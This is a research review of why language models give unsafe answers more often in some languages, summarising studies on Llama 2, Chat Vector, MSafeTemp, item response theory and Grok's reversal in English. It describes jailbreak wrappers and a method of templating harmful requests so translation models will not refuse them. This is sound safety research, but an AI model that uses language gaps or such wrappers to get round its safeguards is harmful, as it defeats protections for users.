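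Reinforcement learning uses a reward model to score the answers. Shen and colleagues trained theirs on translated pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. For each pair, training reduces −log σ(*r*⁺ − *r*⁻), where *r*⁺ and *r*⁻ are the scores of the preferred and rejected answers and σ converts their difference into a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the preferred answer's score rises relative to the rejected answer's.

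The trained reward model ranked the preferred answer higher in 63.3% of pairs in high-resource languages but only 49.4% in low-resource languages, no better than chance. A technique for making reward models more consistent raised these figures only to 65.9% and 49.9%. With a reward model like this, reinforcement learning in Igbo or Kamba rewards answers more or less at random.

Shen and colleagues attribute the failure to pretraining, since the reward model was itself a Llama model trained on little text in these languages. But poor translation could have the same effect by making good and bad answers harder to tell apart. The reward model was also weak in high-resource languages, where reinforcement learning raised the harmful rate 8.6 points above the level after fine-tuning, compared with 7.4 points in low-resource languages. Later methods have made preference training work across languages,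 including one that Lemofouet and colleagues describe as performing well even with noisy data. The 2024 failure therefore doesn't show that preferences are useless in these languages.

### Other explanations for the same results

The similar rates before safety training don't favor any of the three views. A model at that stage rarely refuses in any language, so all three predict similar rates.

The argument therefore depends on the safety data being equally good in every language, but the data were balanced only in the number of examples. A translation system trained on little Kamba will produce poor Kamba, and Shen and colleagues name translation noise as a limitation of their evaluation. If the Kamba examples were partly garbled, a model could fail to learn from them however much Kamba its pretraining text contained. The cause would then be a shortage of good safety data, which is the rival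 explanation.

Meta's chat version also weakens the elimination argument. Its harmful rate in low-resource languages was 23.4 points lower than that of the model without safety training, while translated fine-tuning lowered the rate by only 9.8 points. Both started from the same pretraining, so that pretraining allowed much more improvement in low-resource languages than translated fine-tuning achieved, and better or more extensive safety training produced some of it. Meta did not disclose which languages its safety data covered.

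Nobody measured how much of Llama 2's pretraining text was in each language. Shen and colleagues instead grouped languages by the resources that exist for them in general, and the individual results follow those groups only loosely. Fine-tuning cut the harmful rate by 20 points in Hausa, more than in Chinese (17), Portuguese (16) or French (8). If the amount of pretraining text set the limit, French should have gained more than Hausa. French started from a lower rate (70%, against 89% for Hausa), which may explain part of the difference.

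Whether Llama 2 shows a gap also depends on the measure. All four versions of Llama 2 gave unsafe answers to a smaller share of all requests in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones, because so many of their low-resource answers were irrelevant. The gap that Shen and colleagues set out to explain appears only among on-topic answers. Only about a quarter of the fine-tuned model's low-resource answers were on topic, so each language's harmful rate is based on a small part of the test. GPT-4, by contrast, gave unsafe answers to about 22% of all requests in the low-resource languages and to under 1% in the high-resource ones, so its gap appears on either measure.

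### Adding text to Llama 2

The pretraining view's main prediction is that more pretraining text should narrow the gap, and elimination cannot test this. Shen and colleagues tested it with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with further pretraining on multilingual data for translation. They fine-tuned ALMA on the same translated data as the original Llama 2.

| Model after the same fine-tuning | Harmful rate, high-resource | Harmful rate, low-resource | Gap |
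|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 57.4% | 70.6% | 13.2 points |
| ALMA | 55.0% | 68.2% | 13.2 points |

The harmful rate fell by 2.4 points in both groups, so the gap did not change. Shen and colleagues read this as a sign that more low-resource text helps. But if a shortage of such text were the bottleneck, adding it should have helped low-resource languages more. An equal improvement looks more like a small general benefit of extra training, and 2.4 points is small enough to be noise.

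The comparison is too weak to count heavily against the view, either. Shen and colleagues say that ALMA's data included low-resource languages because it included Flores-200, a collection of translated sentences that researchers mainly use to test translation systems. Flores-200 probably added very little text in any one language, and Shen and colleagues do not give amounts for the five languages they tested.

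### Does added text teach a model to refuse?

Several teams have since adapted models to new languages with much more text and then tested how safe the models were. Their results suggest that text alone does not teach a model to refuse, and that a model adapted without safety training can be much less safe than one adapted with it.

The clearest comparison is slightly older than the Llama 2 experiments. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, continued the pretraining of a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 3.1 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of Traditional Chinese. They then gave it ordinary fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese prompts and answers. For other versions they used Meta's chat model, either by starting from it or by adding what they call a chat vector. This vector is the difference between the parameters of Meta's chat model and those of the untrained model:

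τ = θ(chat) − θ(base)

Adding τ to the Chinese model's parameters gives it the changes made by Meta's chat and safety training, without further training. Huang and colleagues tested each version on 200 Chinese prompts in each of seven categories, such as insults, crime and privacy. These are the averages over the categories.

| How the team built the Chinese model | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|
| Chinese text, then ordinary fine-tuning | 21.4% |
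| Meta's chat model, then Chinese text and ordinary fine-tuning | 7.9% |
| Chinese text, then the chat vector | 6.1% |
| Chinese text, ordinary fine-tuning, then the chat vector | 3.4% |

All four versions were trained on the same Chinese text, so differences in that text cannot be why one was unsafe six times as often as another. The versions differed in whether they had Meta's safety training in some form. That training worked on Chinese prompts even though Huang and colleagues did no separate preference training in Chinese. But ordinary fine-tuning can sometimes be enough. Another Chinese adaptation of Llama, with different fine-tuning data, averaged 1.7% without the vector. Huang and colleagues did not test Meta's unmodified chat model on the same prompts, so the results don't show whether the Chinese text made its refusals more reliable.

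Microsoft researchers Zamir, Hamidouche and colleagues (2026) used similar arithmetic in *BYOL* for languages with far less text. They continued pretraining Google's Gemma 3 on English mixed with either Chichewa, a language of Malawi, or Māori, and then fine-tuned it on instructions. The mixtures contained 433 million and 745 million tokens respectively, and part of the Chichewa and Māori text was machine-translated from English. They then merged the adapted models with Google's instruction-tuned version. The merged 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model averaged 50.9 on a set of Chichewa tests, compared with 36.9 for Google's version.

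Before merging, the adapted models did badly on English tests of bias and toxicity. On ToxiGen, where higher is better, the 4-billion-parameter Chichewa model scored 42.5, against 81.5 for Google's version. Merging raised its score to 77.6. A simple explanation is that the adapted models started from Gemma before Google's instruction and safety training, so they lacked that training until the merge. Toxic text in the pretraining data is an unlikely cause, since the team had removed toxic and harmful material.

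This project comes close to the experiment needed to test the pretraining view. It has the same model with and without a large amount of added text, and a way to give both versions the same safety training. But Zamir and colleagues ran their bias and toxicity tests only in English and did not measure refusals in Chichewa or Māori. They do not expect merging to guarantee safety in those languages, and they call for safety data in them.

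Released models adapted to a region show no consistent safety benefit from the extra text. *IndoSafety* (Azmi, Al Kautsar and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on harmful prompts in Indonesian. SahabatAI, an Indonesian adaptation of Gemma 2, gave unsafe answers to 19.3% of the prompts in the main test, compared with 5.2% for Gemma 2 itself. Of the models built for Southeast Asia, SeaLLMs did well at 8.5%, and Sailor2 was the worst of all ten at 36.7%. These models also differ in their later training, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the text, but it does show that specialising in a language does not guarantee safety in it. Apertus, which was built for many languages from the start, still had a safety gap in both of its original sizes.

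### When adaptation weakens refusals

Adapting a model that already refuses can also make it refuse less. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Upadhayay and Behzadan in which fine-tuning on new or invented languages weakened safety even though the data were harmless. Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Layer-wise Swapping for Generalizable Multilingual Safety*, found the same effect with real languages. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 on 70,000 to 80,000 ordinary instructions in Korean, Bengali, Swahili or Telugu. The average rate of unsafe answers in the training language rose from 46.0% to 53.9% for Llama and from 41.4% to 51.9% for Qwen. Rates from a second automatic judge were lower but also rose for both models.

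Most of the increase came from Korean, which has the most text of the four languages. Qwen's Korean rate rose from 10.7% to 44.6%, while its Swahili rate, already 72.9%, barely changed. Qwen started with far more good refusals in Korean than in Swahili, so it had more to lose there.

Fine-tuning may make a model less safe in a language even when the training examples include none of that language. In *Lost in Refusal* (2026), Nikkumbh, Kang and Pham fine-tuned Tiny Aya, a small multilingual model, on 1,800 harmless instructions in English, Korean and Chinese. An automatic judge flagged 5.2% of its Korean answers to harmful requests before fine-tuning and 17.9% afterwards, with no clear change in English. When the researchers used only the English and Chinese examples, the Korean rate still rose to about 18%. Three native speakers from outside the team, who did not know which model had produced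 each answer, also found that Korean answers had become less safe, but the increase they found was only about 40% to 75% as large as the judge's. Korean refusals therefore seem to have been more fragile than English ones, and almost any further training could weaken them.

The effect is not always in this direction. In *The Heterogeneous Safety Impacts of Benign Multilingual Fine-Tuning*, Hawkins, Rawal and colleagues (2026) trained six small models on the same 1,000 harmless examples in nine languages. After training in Portuguese, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 complied with four times as many harmful requests in Portuguese as before. The smallest Qwen3 model complied with harmful requests less often after training in almost every language, though it may simply have deteriorated. Changes in safety did not consistently follow changes in general ability.

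All of these experiments used instructions and answers, which train a model to respond helpfully. Ordinary news or encyclopaedia text might interfere with refusals less. The results are therefore better evidence about the side effects of adaptation than about how a model would benefit from more Swahili text in pretraining.

### Text as a condition for safety training to work

This evidence fits better with the weaker claim that safety training works in a language only once a model has been trained on enough text in it. For example, Azmi and colleagues fine-tuned Sailor2 on 2,014 harmful prompts in formal Indonesian with safe answers, and its unsafe rate in formal Indonesian fell from 40.2% to 7.0%. The rate also fell from 39.2% to 9.0% in Javanese and from 35.6% to 9.0% in Sundanese, with no safety examples in either. Sailor2's developers had built it for the region's languages, while Llama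 2 gained nothing from safety examples in Kamba. The prompts and the quality of the examples also differed, so pretraining text is only one possible reason for the contrast.

*Who Bridges Safety?* (2026) reports a similar result for a method that trains the parts of a model that handle safety across languages. Including text in lower-resource languages made safety behaviour transfer more stably from high-resource languages.

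Shin and Hwang's results show how much this carry-over can vary between two models of the same size. They fine-tuned both on about 2,000 English safety examples and tested them in the other four languages.

| Language | Llama 3.1, before | Llama 3.1, after | Qwen3, before | Qwen3, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | 37.8% | 11.8% | 10.7% | 6.6% |
| Bengali | 42.8% | 20.0% | 32.0% | 31.5% |
| Swahili | 55.9% | 33.4% | 72.9% | 75.8% |
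| Telugu | 47.4% | 31.5% | 50.0% | 51.2% |

English examples made Llama safer in all four languages but helped Qwen only in Korean. The pretraining view can explain this if Qwen was pretrained on much less Bengali, Swahili and Telugu text than Llama was. Shin and Hwang do not report how much text in these languages either model was trained on, and the two companies' earlier safety training could also explain the difference.

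## The view that each language needs its own safety data

A model can understand a language well and still answer harmful requests in it. Models learn to refuse from examples, and they may refuse only in the languages and for the kinds of harm that those examples cover. Apertus v1.5 looks like a case of this, since it became more likely to refuse in English but not in Hausa. If this view is right, Apertus's developers should train it on harmful requests and refusals in Hausa.

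The argument is stronger for harms specific to one place. A slur, a militia's name or the date of a massacre may mean a great deal in one country and nothing in another. In Switzerland, "Sozialtourismus" ("welfare tourism") is a loaded word in arguments about asylum seekers, though it sounds harmless in translation. English safety examples translated into Swiss German would include many general insults but probably not that word. Neuwinger and colleagues argue that handling such harms depends on how broadly a model knows a culture, so safety learned in English carries over to them poorly.

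However, a model can learn some of that from ordinary text. A model trained on Swiss newspapers has probably encountered the word. The safety-data view therefore holds only if a model that has learned the word will still help with hateful requests that use it until someone trains it to refuse them.

Researchers can fairly easily show that safety examples in a language make a model safer in that language. Showing that the model needed examples in that particular language is harder, because it requires a comparison with languages or harms that the training left out.

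### Small sets of translated examples

In 2023, Deng and colleagues tried the cheapest way to get safety data in each language, which is to have the model generate it. Their method, Self-Defence, starts with a few English examples, some pairing harmful requests with safe answers and others pairing ordinary questions with useful answers. The model generates more examples of both kinds and translates them into each target language. The researchers then fine-tune the model on the whole collection.

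For ChatGPT, the researchers translated 50 English pairs, about 15 of which concerned harmful requests, into nine languages, making 500 pairs including the originals. The average rate of unsafe answers in the nine languages fell from 10.19% to 3.95%. When the researchers added a known instruction for defeating safeguards, the rate fell from 80.92% to 60.00%.

A drop of about 60% from roughly 15 safety examples per language suggests that ChatGPT already had most of what it needed to refuse in these languages. But Deng and colleagues didn't test a version trained only on the English pairs, so a little extra safety training in any language might have produced the same drop.

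Deng and colleagues also varied the share of safety examples from none to all. More safety examples made the model safer but lowered its accuracy on two multilingual tests of reasoning and common sense. They suspect accuracy fell because most of the safe answers contained only a refusal and a brief reason.

Other teams have also used models to produce the examples. *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* describes a method by Üstün and colleagues in which a stronger model answers with safety instructions, and a second model learns to give similar answers without the instructions. Human experts found that this cut harmful answers by 78% to 89%.

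### Global and local harms

Translated examples cannot test the argument about local harms, because they carry over the harms that English speakers thought of. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) paid native speakers of eight languages to write harmful prompts from scratch, about 780 to 1,010 per language. The writers marked each prompt as global if people anywhere would recognize the harm, or local if recognizing it takes some knowledge of the culture or its history. One local prompt in Filipino demeans the Badjao, an indigenous people whom Philippine schools have long left out. About a third of the 7,419 prompts were local, with the share ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino.

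This was too little for training, so the researchers took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language and had a model rephrase them many times. Two models answered the rephrased prompts, and GPT-4 chose the better answer in each pair. The researchers then trained an 8-billion-parameter version of Aya 23, a multilingual model from Cohere, in six of the languages: English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic. Safety examples made up 15% of the main training mix, and general examples made up the rest.

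Fine-tuning on the preferred answers cut harmful answers by 56.6% on a translated test. Adding DPO gave a similar reduction of 54.7%, and the model's answers to ordinary questions beat the original model's 71% of the time, so the safety gains did not make it less useful on that measure.

Gains on the prompts that native speakers wrote varied a good deal by language. Harmful answers fell by 79.0% in Arabic and 72.4% in Hindi, but only 32.1% in French, where answers to local prompts became more harmful. Aakanksha and colleagues suggest that their training helps most in languages that are scarce in a model's earlier training. Shen and colleagues found the opposite with Llama 2, although Hindi and Arabic have far more text than Igbo or Kamba.

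The researchers trained versions of the model on only one kind of prompt to test whether preventing local harms requires local examples. The table shows the rates of harmful answers after fine-tuning and DPO. The first row is approximate because it is calculated from the reported percentage reductions.

| Safety examples in the training | Local prompts | Global prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | about 26% | about 36% |
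| Global only | 10.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 7.6% | 8.0% |
| Both | 10.6% | 12.9% |

Training on global examples alone removed nearly 60% of the harmful answers to local prompts, so a model can learn a good deal about local harms without seeing local examples. Training on local examples worked better, but it also worked better on global prompts, where local knowledge should not matter. Adding global examples to the local ones removed this advantage. If the model had been missing local knowledge, training on both should have kept most of the benefit. The local examples may have been better training material, perhaps because they were more varied or harder. With fine-tuning alone, the choice of examples made much less difference (10.5% to 11.4% on local prompts).

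GPT-4 also graded the answers, more leniently than native speakers did. On a sample, native speakers rated 56.7% of the original model's answers harmful, while GPT-4 rated 30.8% harmful. After fine-tuning and DPO, the figures were 30.5% and 14.4%. Both sets of ratings show a large improvement, but differences of 3 or 4 points between training mixes are hard to trust when GPT-4 flags only about half as many answers as people do. Aakanksha and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that GPT-4 judges local harms poorly.

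### Turning English requests into templates

Paying native speakers to write harmful prompts is slow, and few such projects cover languages like Yoruba. Machine translation is also difficult, because a well-trained model often refuses to translate a harmful request. Neuwinger and colleagues avoided this problem in MSafeTemp, a dataset they released in October 2026, by removing the harmful words before translating.

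A model first finds the few words that make a request harmful and replaces each with a slot, which records what type of thing belongs there. It then translates the remaining harmless template and fills the slots directly in the target language. A mild, invented request about dodging fares illustrates the steps here in English.

| Step | Text |
|---|---|
| Original request | How can I ride the train without paying? |
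| Template | How can I ride ⟨transport⟩ without ⟨requirement⟩? |
| General filling | How can I ride the bus without buying a ticket? |
| Local filling | How can I ride the Zurich tram without a valid pass? |
| Harmless filling | How can I ride the train without printing my ticket? |

The harmless version matters as much as the harmful ones because its wording is almost the same, so a model that learns to refuse whatever sounds like fare-dodging will wrongly refuse it. Training on both pushes the model to base its response on what the person is asking for.

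The model rewrites each sentence around the new words because pasting them in would break the grammar of languages such as Zulu and Korean. Each template also has two paraphrases, and each of the three versions has up to five fillings, giving up to 15 harmful variants of one request in one language. A second model from another family checks every stage.

The local terms that fill the templates come from what Neuwinger and colleagues call cultural cards. Each card lists groups, organisations, events, public figures and loaded concepts for one language, and most have a few dozen names. Models wrote and checked nearly all the cards, and the researchers edited only those in languages they knew. The checking model applied a strict standard for where a local name makes sense and accepted local names in only 28% of the training templates.

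The team turned 2,500 English requests from WildGuardMix, a public safety dataset, into about 1.8 million prompts in 44 languages. They held out the prompts derived from 500 of those requests for testing. None of the requests in the separate 60-language HarmBench test were used in training.

The 1.8 million prompts all derive from the same 2,500 English requests, so they are less varied than one would expect from such a large dataset. Local names can appear only where they fit one of those requests, and harms with no English counterpart cannot appear at all. The African experts who contributed to UbuntuGuard, by contrast, could write about whatever worried them.

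People who work on AI safety and speak the languages made 600 judgements on a sample of the prompts. They rated the prompts 4.43 out of 5 for naturalness and 4.46 for cultural fit. They agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels but only 65% of the "harmless" ones. They would have labelled 19% of the "harmless" prompts harmful, often because a fictional or softened request still seemed harmful to them.

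The sample covered ten European languages and Chinese. Nobody checked the Yoruba, Amharic or Bengali prompts this way, although translation is most likely to go wrong in languages like these. Even within the sample, Greek scored only 3.38 for naturalness and French 3.64.

### Results of training on MSafeTemp

Neuwinger and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned each on a mixture of refusals, helpful answers to harmless requests and a large amount of general instruction data. Then they applied DPO to answers the fine-tuned model had written. The table gives averages across languages on the HarmBench-derived test.

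| Model | Unsafe, before | Unsafe, fine-tuned | Unsafe, after DPO | Over-refusal, before | Over-refusal, fine-tuned | Over-refusal, after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 10.3% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 10.3% | 13.4% | 6.3% |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.3% | 23.2% | 13.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.9% | 1.7% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 14.1% | 5.3% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 21.5% | 4.3% | 2.9% | 2.7% | 28.4% | 19.8% |

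For three of the models, fine-tuning accounted for most of the reduction in unsafe answers, and DPO then reversed much of the resulting increase in refusals. This happened because the fine-tuned models rarely complied with harmful requests, which left few bad answers for DPO to learn from. For the first Apertus, about nine in ten of the 58,272 DPO pairs concerned harmless requests, so DPO mostly trained the model to be helpful again.

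The gap between the average unsafe rate and the English rate also narrowed. For Apertus 8B, the English rate fell from 5.5% to 0.9%, and the gap shrank from 4.8 points to 0.5. For Olmo, the gap shrank from about 20 points to 2.6. For Llama, it shrank from 6.0 points to 1.8, but the ratio of the average rate to the English rate rose from 1.6 to 10 because the English rate dropped to 0.2%.

The gains also held when the researchers wrapped the requests in known tricks for defeating safeguards. The share of unsafe answers fell from 31.8% to 0.2% for Apertus 8B and from 24.6% to 0.5% for Llama. The training data included wrapped requests of this kind.

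Olmo's improvement is less impressive than it looks because its over-refusal rate rose sevenfold in languages other than English, while staying at about 10% in English. In Swahili, unsafe answers fell from 20.3% to 1.0%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.3% to 45.1%. Olmo seems to have learned to refuse Swahili requests more readily in general. Llama did better, cutting its unsafe rate in Swahili from 16.8% to 2.6% with almost no change in over-refusal (5.8% to 5.6%).

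The over-refusal figures rely on disputed "harmless" labels and also count hedged and partial answers as refusals. In a check on Apertus and Llama, these answers made up most of the refusals that fine-tuning added.

General ability declined, mainly in mathematics. After both stages, Llama's score on GSM8K, a school mathematics test, had fallen from 84.0 to 68.5, and Apertus 8B's had fallen from 63.3 to 51.4. Neuwinger and colleagues think the general instruction data they mixed in may be partly responsible. If so, better data could prevent some of the loss.

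Safety examples in many languages can clearly make a small model much safer in those languages. But like Self-Defence, these experiments lack a control model trained on a comparable amount of English safety data, so some of the improvement may come from more and better safety training of any sort.

### Languages with no examples in the training

The 60-language test includes 16 languages that are missing from the training data. If each language needed its own examples, those 16 languages should have improved much less than the others.

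The untrained languages improved almost as much as the trained ones. For Apertus 8B, the share of unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 1.1% in the trained languages other than English and from 11.0% to 2.3% in the untrained ones. Llama's share started at 16.0% in both groups and fell to 2.0% in the trained languages and 2.1% in the untrained ones. Olmo's fell from 24.3% to 2.8% in the trained languages and from 15.1% to 3.3% in the untrained ones. Neuwinger and colleagues conclude that the models learned to refuse in a way that carries across languages.

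This result counts against the strict version of the view. Apertus ended between 1.3% and 1.7% in Basque, Georgian and Welsh, which are untrained languages with no close relatives in the training data. Close relatives might explain the improvement in some other untrained languages, such as Bosnian, because the training data includes Croatian and Serbian.

Most of the remaining average difference for Apertus, though, comes from two untrained languages, Hausa and Zulu. In the other 14, it ended at 2.1% or less. The comparison with the three African languages in the training data is striking.

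| Language | In the training data | Apertus 8B | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | Yes | 13.9% → 1.4% | 16.8% → 2.6% | 20.3% → 1.0% |
| Yoruba | Yes | 26.7% → 1.2% | 20.4% → 2.4% | 15.7% → 2.6% |
| Amharic | Yes | 31.8% → 1.3% | 15.3% → 3.6% | 5.8% → 23.1% |
| Hausa | No | 11.1% → 6.9% | 8.7% → 3.6% | 19.4% → 6.0% |
| Zulu | No | 12.4% → 9.7% | 26.9% → 6.4% | 16.7% → 3.2% |

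After training, Apertus gave unsafe answers about five to eight times as often in Hausa and Zulu as in the three trained languages. Safety examples in a language may therefore matter most when the model knows that language least, because behaviour learned in other languages carries over badly. But two languages are limited evidence, and the pattern is weaker in Llama, where Hausa ended level with Amharic.

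The starting rates also call for some caution, because in an earlier run the same Apertus model gave unsafe answers to only 9.6% of requests in Yoruba and 4.9% in Amharic. That run scored every answer, and the researchers later added a filter for degenerate answers, which may explain much of the difference. The rates after training are more reliable for comparison.

Olmo's Amharic result is the oddest in the table. The training data contained thousands of Amharic prompts, yet the model became four times as likely to answer harmful requests, and it refused none of the harmless ones. Olmo may have seen so little Amharic text before this training that it could barely answer anything, and the training may have taught it to respond without teaching it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. This explanation and Llama 2's failure with Kamba would both fit the idea that safety data works only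 if a model has already been trained on enough ordinary text in the language. Apertus, however, learned to refuse in Amharic from data in the same collection.

### Do local names make requests more dangerous?

Neuwinger and colleagues also used the local fillings to test released models. For most models, requests that named a real local group got past safeguards less often than plain translations did. Local requests had the lower average success rate for five of the seven models compared on the HarmBench-derived test, and for six of seven on the WildGuardMix-derived test. The 8-billion-parameter Apertus was an exception on the first test, where the success rate was 10.1% for plain translations and 12.4% for local requests across the languages that had both.

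These averages partly compare different requests, because only about a quarter of the templates could take a local name. The researchers therefore ran a closer comparison in twelve languages, matching prompts by underlying request and language. Local names made little difference to how often the models failed. Apertus 8B gave unsafe answers to 11.2% of the prompts with general names and 13.1% of those with local names in the same wording. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3.1, the rates were 14.0% and 13.3%.

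The kind of name did change which requests got through. Of the requests that got past a model with at least one kind of name, only 40% to 45% got past it with both. In one German example, the small Olmo model refused five versions of a request to organise harassment, including one aimed at a football referee. It complied when the request named a real far-right movement and used that movement's insult for naturalised citizens, but it refused this version after training on MSafeTemp.

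Neuwinger and colleagues take this as a sign that local data exposes failures that translation misses. That is true of the German example, but the overlap figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because models respond inconsistently to different fillings in general. In the same study, testing one filling per template missed roughly half of the templates that could make a model fail. Two different sets of general names might well produce just as much disagreement, and without that comparison it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from culture.

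The training results are a better test of whether a model needs local examples from each culture. The training data included no names from the 15 untrained languages with local requests. Even so, Apertus's rate of unsafe answers to local requests in those languages fell from 13.7% to 0.1%, and Llama's fell from 10.5% to 1.3%. In Hausa, Apertus's rate on local requests fell from 17.0% to zero, a much bigger improvement than on plain translations.

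It appears that local examples from some cultures can teach a model to refuse local requests from other cultures, at least when the model recognizes the names. It remains untested whether this works for harms that a native speaker would think of but an English template would not contain. Aakanksha and colleagues found an increase in harmful answers to local French prompts, so results for these harms can differ even in a language with plenty of text.

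### Methods that need less data in each language

If refusals carry over this well, developers may not need a large dataset for every language. Some studies use English data alone. Aakanksha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Li and colleagues in which DPO on English preferences made models less toxic in other languages too. Shin and Hwang's English safety examples produced clear gains for Llama but few for Qwen.

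Another approach treats the model's own behaviour in English as the standard. In 2025, Zhao and colleagues proposed multilingual reward gap optimisation (MPO). The reward gap is how strongly a model favours a safe answer over an unsafe one. MPO trains the model until this gap is about as large in other languages as in English, so flaws in the translated answers should do less damage than in ordinary preference training.

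Neuwinger and colleagues used the 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues had translated into nine languages to test a public Llama model trained with MPO. These are the rates of unsafe answers in Deng and colleagues' language groups.

| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | English | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's release | 1.6% | 1.4% | 4.1% | 4.3% |
| With MPO | 1.6% | 2.0% | 4.5% | 5.1% |
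| With MSafeTemp, fine-tuning and DPO | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 1.7% |

MPO made no real difference here. The rise in the low-resource languages was about eight more unsafe answers out of 945. Meta's model already failed rarely on these prompts, which left little room for improvement, but MSafeTemp still improved on it. This is one test by a competing team with its own judge, so it gives reason to doubt MPO but doesn't refute it.

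MSafeTemp's advantage could come from something other than covering the right languages, because its data are also newer and far more plentiful, and they include attacks that MPO's may not. On the same test, a Llama model trained on RefusEU, the refusal data that Krasnodębska and colleagues built for European languages, gave almost no unsafe answers in any group, including Bengali, Swahili and Javanese. However, a model that refused nearly everything would get the same score, and the test has no harmless requests that would reveal such over-refusal.

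## What unsafe-response rates do and do not measure

All three explanations depend on models being safer in English than in other languages. This is true in most tests, but some models are less safe in English, and a single model can have a wide gap between languages on one set of requests and none on another.

Said and Sani (2025), in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, compared the safety of models' answers in English and Hausa. They worded 60 harmful requests about threats familiar in Nigeria, such as local fraud schemes, in four ways each, and had native speakers draft the Hausa versions. GPT-5.1 followed the usual pattern, answering safely more often in English (45.4%) than in Hausa (30.8%). Claude 4.5 Opus showed the reverse (37.1% in English and 44.6% in Hausa), and Gemini 3 Pro did badly in both languages (25.4% and 27.9%).

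The choice of requests can matter as much as the choice of model. In *TukaBench*, Akinode, Li and colleagues (2026) tested models in seven African languages, using 100 requests translated from a standard English test and 343 new ones about African settings. On the translated requests, DeepSeek 3.2 gave no unsafe answers in English and averaged 19.3% in the African languages. On the new requests, its rates were 22.2% in English and 19.8% in the African languages. The gap disappeared because the English rate rose, while the African average barely changed. One reason may be that the team wrote the new requests in English and dropped those that GPT-5.2 easily refused, which would leave requests that are especially difficult in English.

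### Separating the model, the request and the language

An unsafe-response rate combines how cautious a model is, how hard the requests are to refuse, and the effect of the language used. In May 2026, researchers published an attempt to separate these factors with item response theory, a method from educational testing. Examiners use it to estimate each pupil's ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers. Here the models are the pupils, the harmful requests are the questions, and a safe response counts as a correct answer.

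The team used the 315 prompts that Deng and colleagues had translated into nine languages. They tested 16 commercial models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek, most of them at four settings of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, for about 1.9 million answers. The model they fitted is:

P(safe) = σ(α[(θ + δ) − (β + γ + τ)])

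The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The other terms are:

- θ: how safe the model is in general
- δ: how much better or worse this model does in this language
- β: how hard the prompt is to answer safely in English
- γ: how much harder the language makes prompts in general, for all models
- τ: how much harder this prompt is in this language, beyond γ
- α: how sharply the prompt separates safer models from less safe ones

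In English, δ, γ and τ are zero by definition. In an invented example with α = 1, θ = 2 and β = 0, the probability of a safe answer in English is σ(2), or 0.88. In another language with δ = −0.5, γ = 0.3 and τ = 0.7, it is σ(1.5 − 1.0) = σ(0.5), or 0.62, so the gap is 26 percentage points. If the prompt is much easier to refuse, with β = −3, and nothing else changes, the probabilities become 0.99 and 0.97, and the gap is about 2 points. Two test sets can therefore give very different gaps even if the language has the same effect in both.

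General safety training should raise θ, and so should scale if larger models are more careful in every language. Scale could also raise δ by improving a model's grasp of a particular language, but so could more pretraining text or safety examples in that language. A low δ for Swahili could therefore reflect a lack of any of the three. A cause that affects every model could change γ instead. If all 16 models had seen too little Javanese, they would all do worse in it, and the method would count this as a property of Javanese. The last term, τ, should pick up problems with individual requests, such as a bad translation or a harm that developers have covered in English but not in Thai.

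The split between γ and τ is approximate. To tell them apart, the team chose 40 prompts that seemed to behave alike in all ten languages and used them as fixed points. In simulations resembling the real data, between 3% and 27% of the chosen prompts varied by language, depending on how common such prompts were.

### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. These were all 16 configurations of xAI's Grok, all 4 of DeepSeek and 2 of the 5 Claude configurations. None of the 36 configurations from OpenAI and Google was least safe in English, and the GPT models were often least safe in Swahili or Javanese.

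The figure of 22 overstates how widespread the reversal is, because configurations of one model differ only in randomness. With one configuration per model, the reversal appears in 6 of 16 models, and 4 of those are versions of Grok. But Grok's reversal is large. Its versions without step-by-step reasoning gave unsafe answers to 35.4% of prompts in English and 18.8% in Bengali. With reasoning, the rates were 10.0% and 6.8%.

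Grok's results are large enough to distort the average. Averaged over all 61 configurations, English had the highest unsafe rate, although nearly two-thirds of the configurations were least safe in another language. *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) criticises many of the tests it reviewed for reporting averages that hide such differences.

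The reversal also appeared on a second set of prompts with machine translations, and other researchers have found weak signs of it. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares models' safety scores in English with their scores over four languages, including English. On a scale from 0 to 1, two DeepSeek models scored 0.03 higher on the full set than in English. Grok 4.3 scored the same on both, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 had perfect scores on both, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 in English to 0.53 on the full set. Without English, Gemini's score would be about 0.49.

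*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a joint test by national AI safety institutes and other public bodies. Two open models were generally a little safer in English than in nine other languages. This pattern reversed only for requests for private information, where English was about 8 points less safe than the best other language for one model and 14 points less safe for the other.

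None of the three explanations predicts a reversal, because English has the most text and safety data, and models understand it best. The team that fitted the item response model cannot explain the cause, though they suggest that companies may aim for different balances between helpfulness and safety. Some developers may also train their models to refuse less, mainly in English, but this is untested. If that training carries over only partly to Bengali, the model will look safer in Bengali because of the same incomplete transfer that makes other models look less safe in it.

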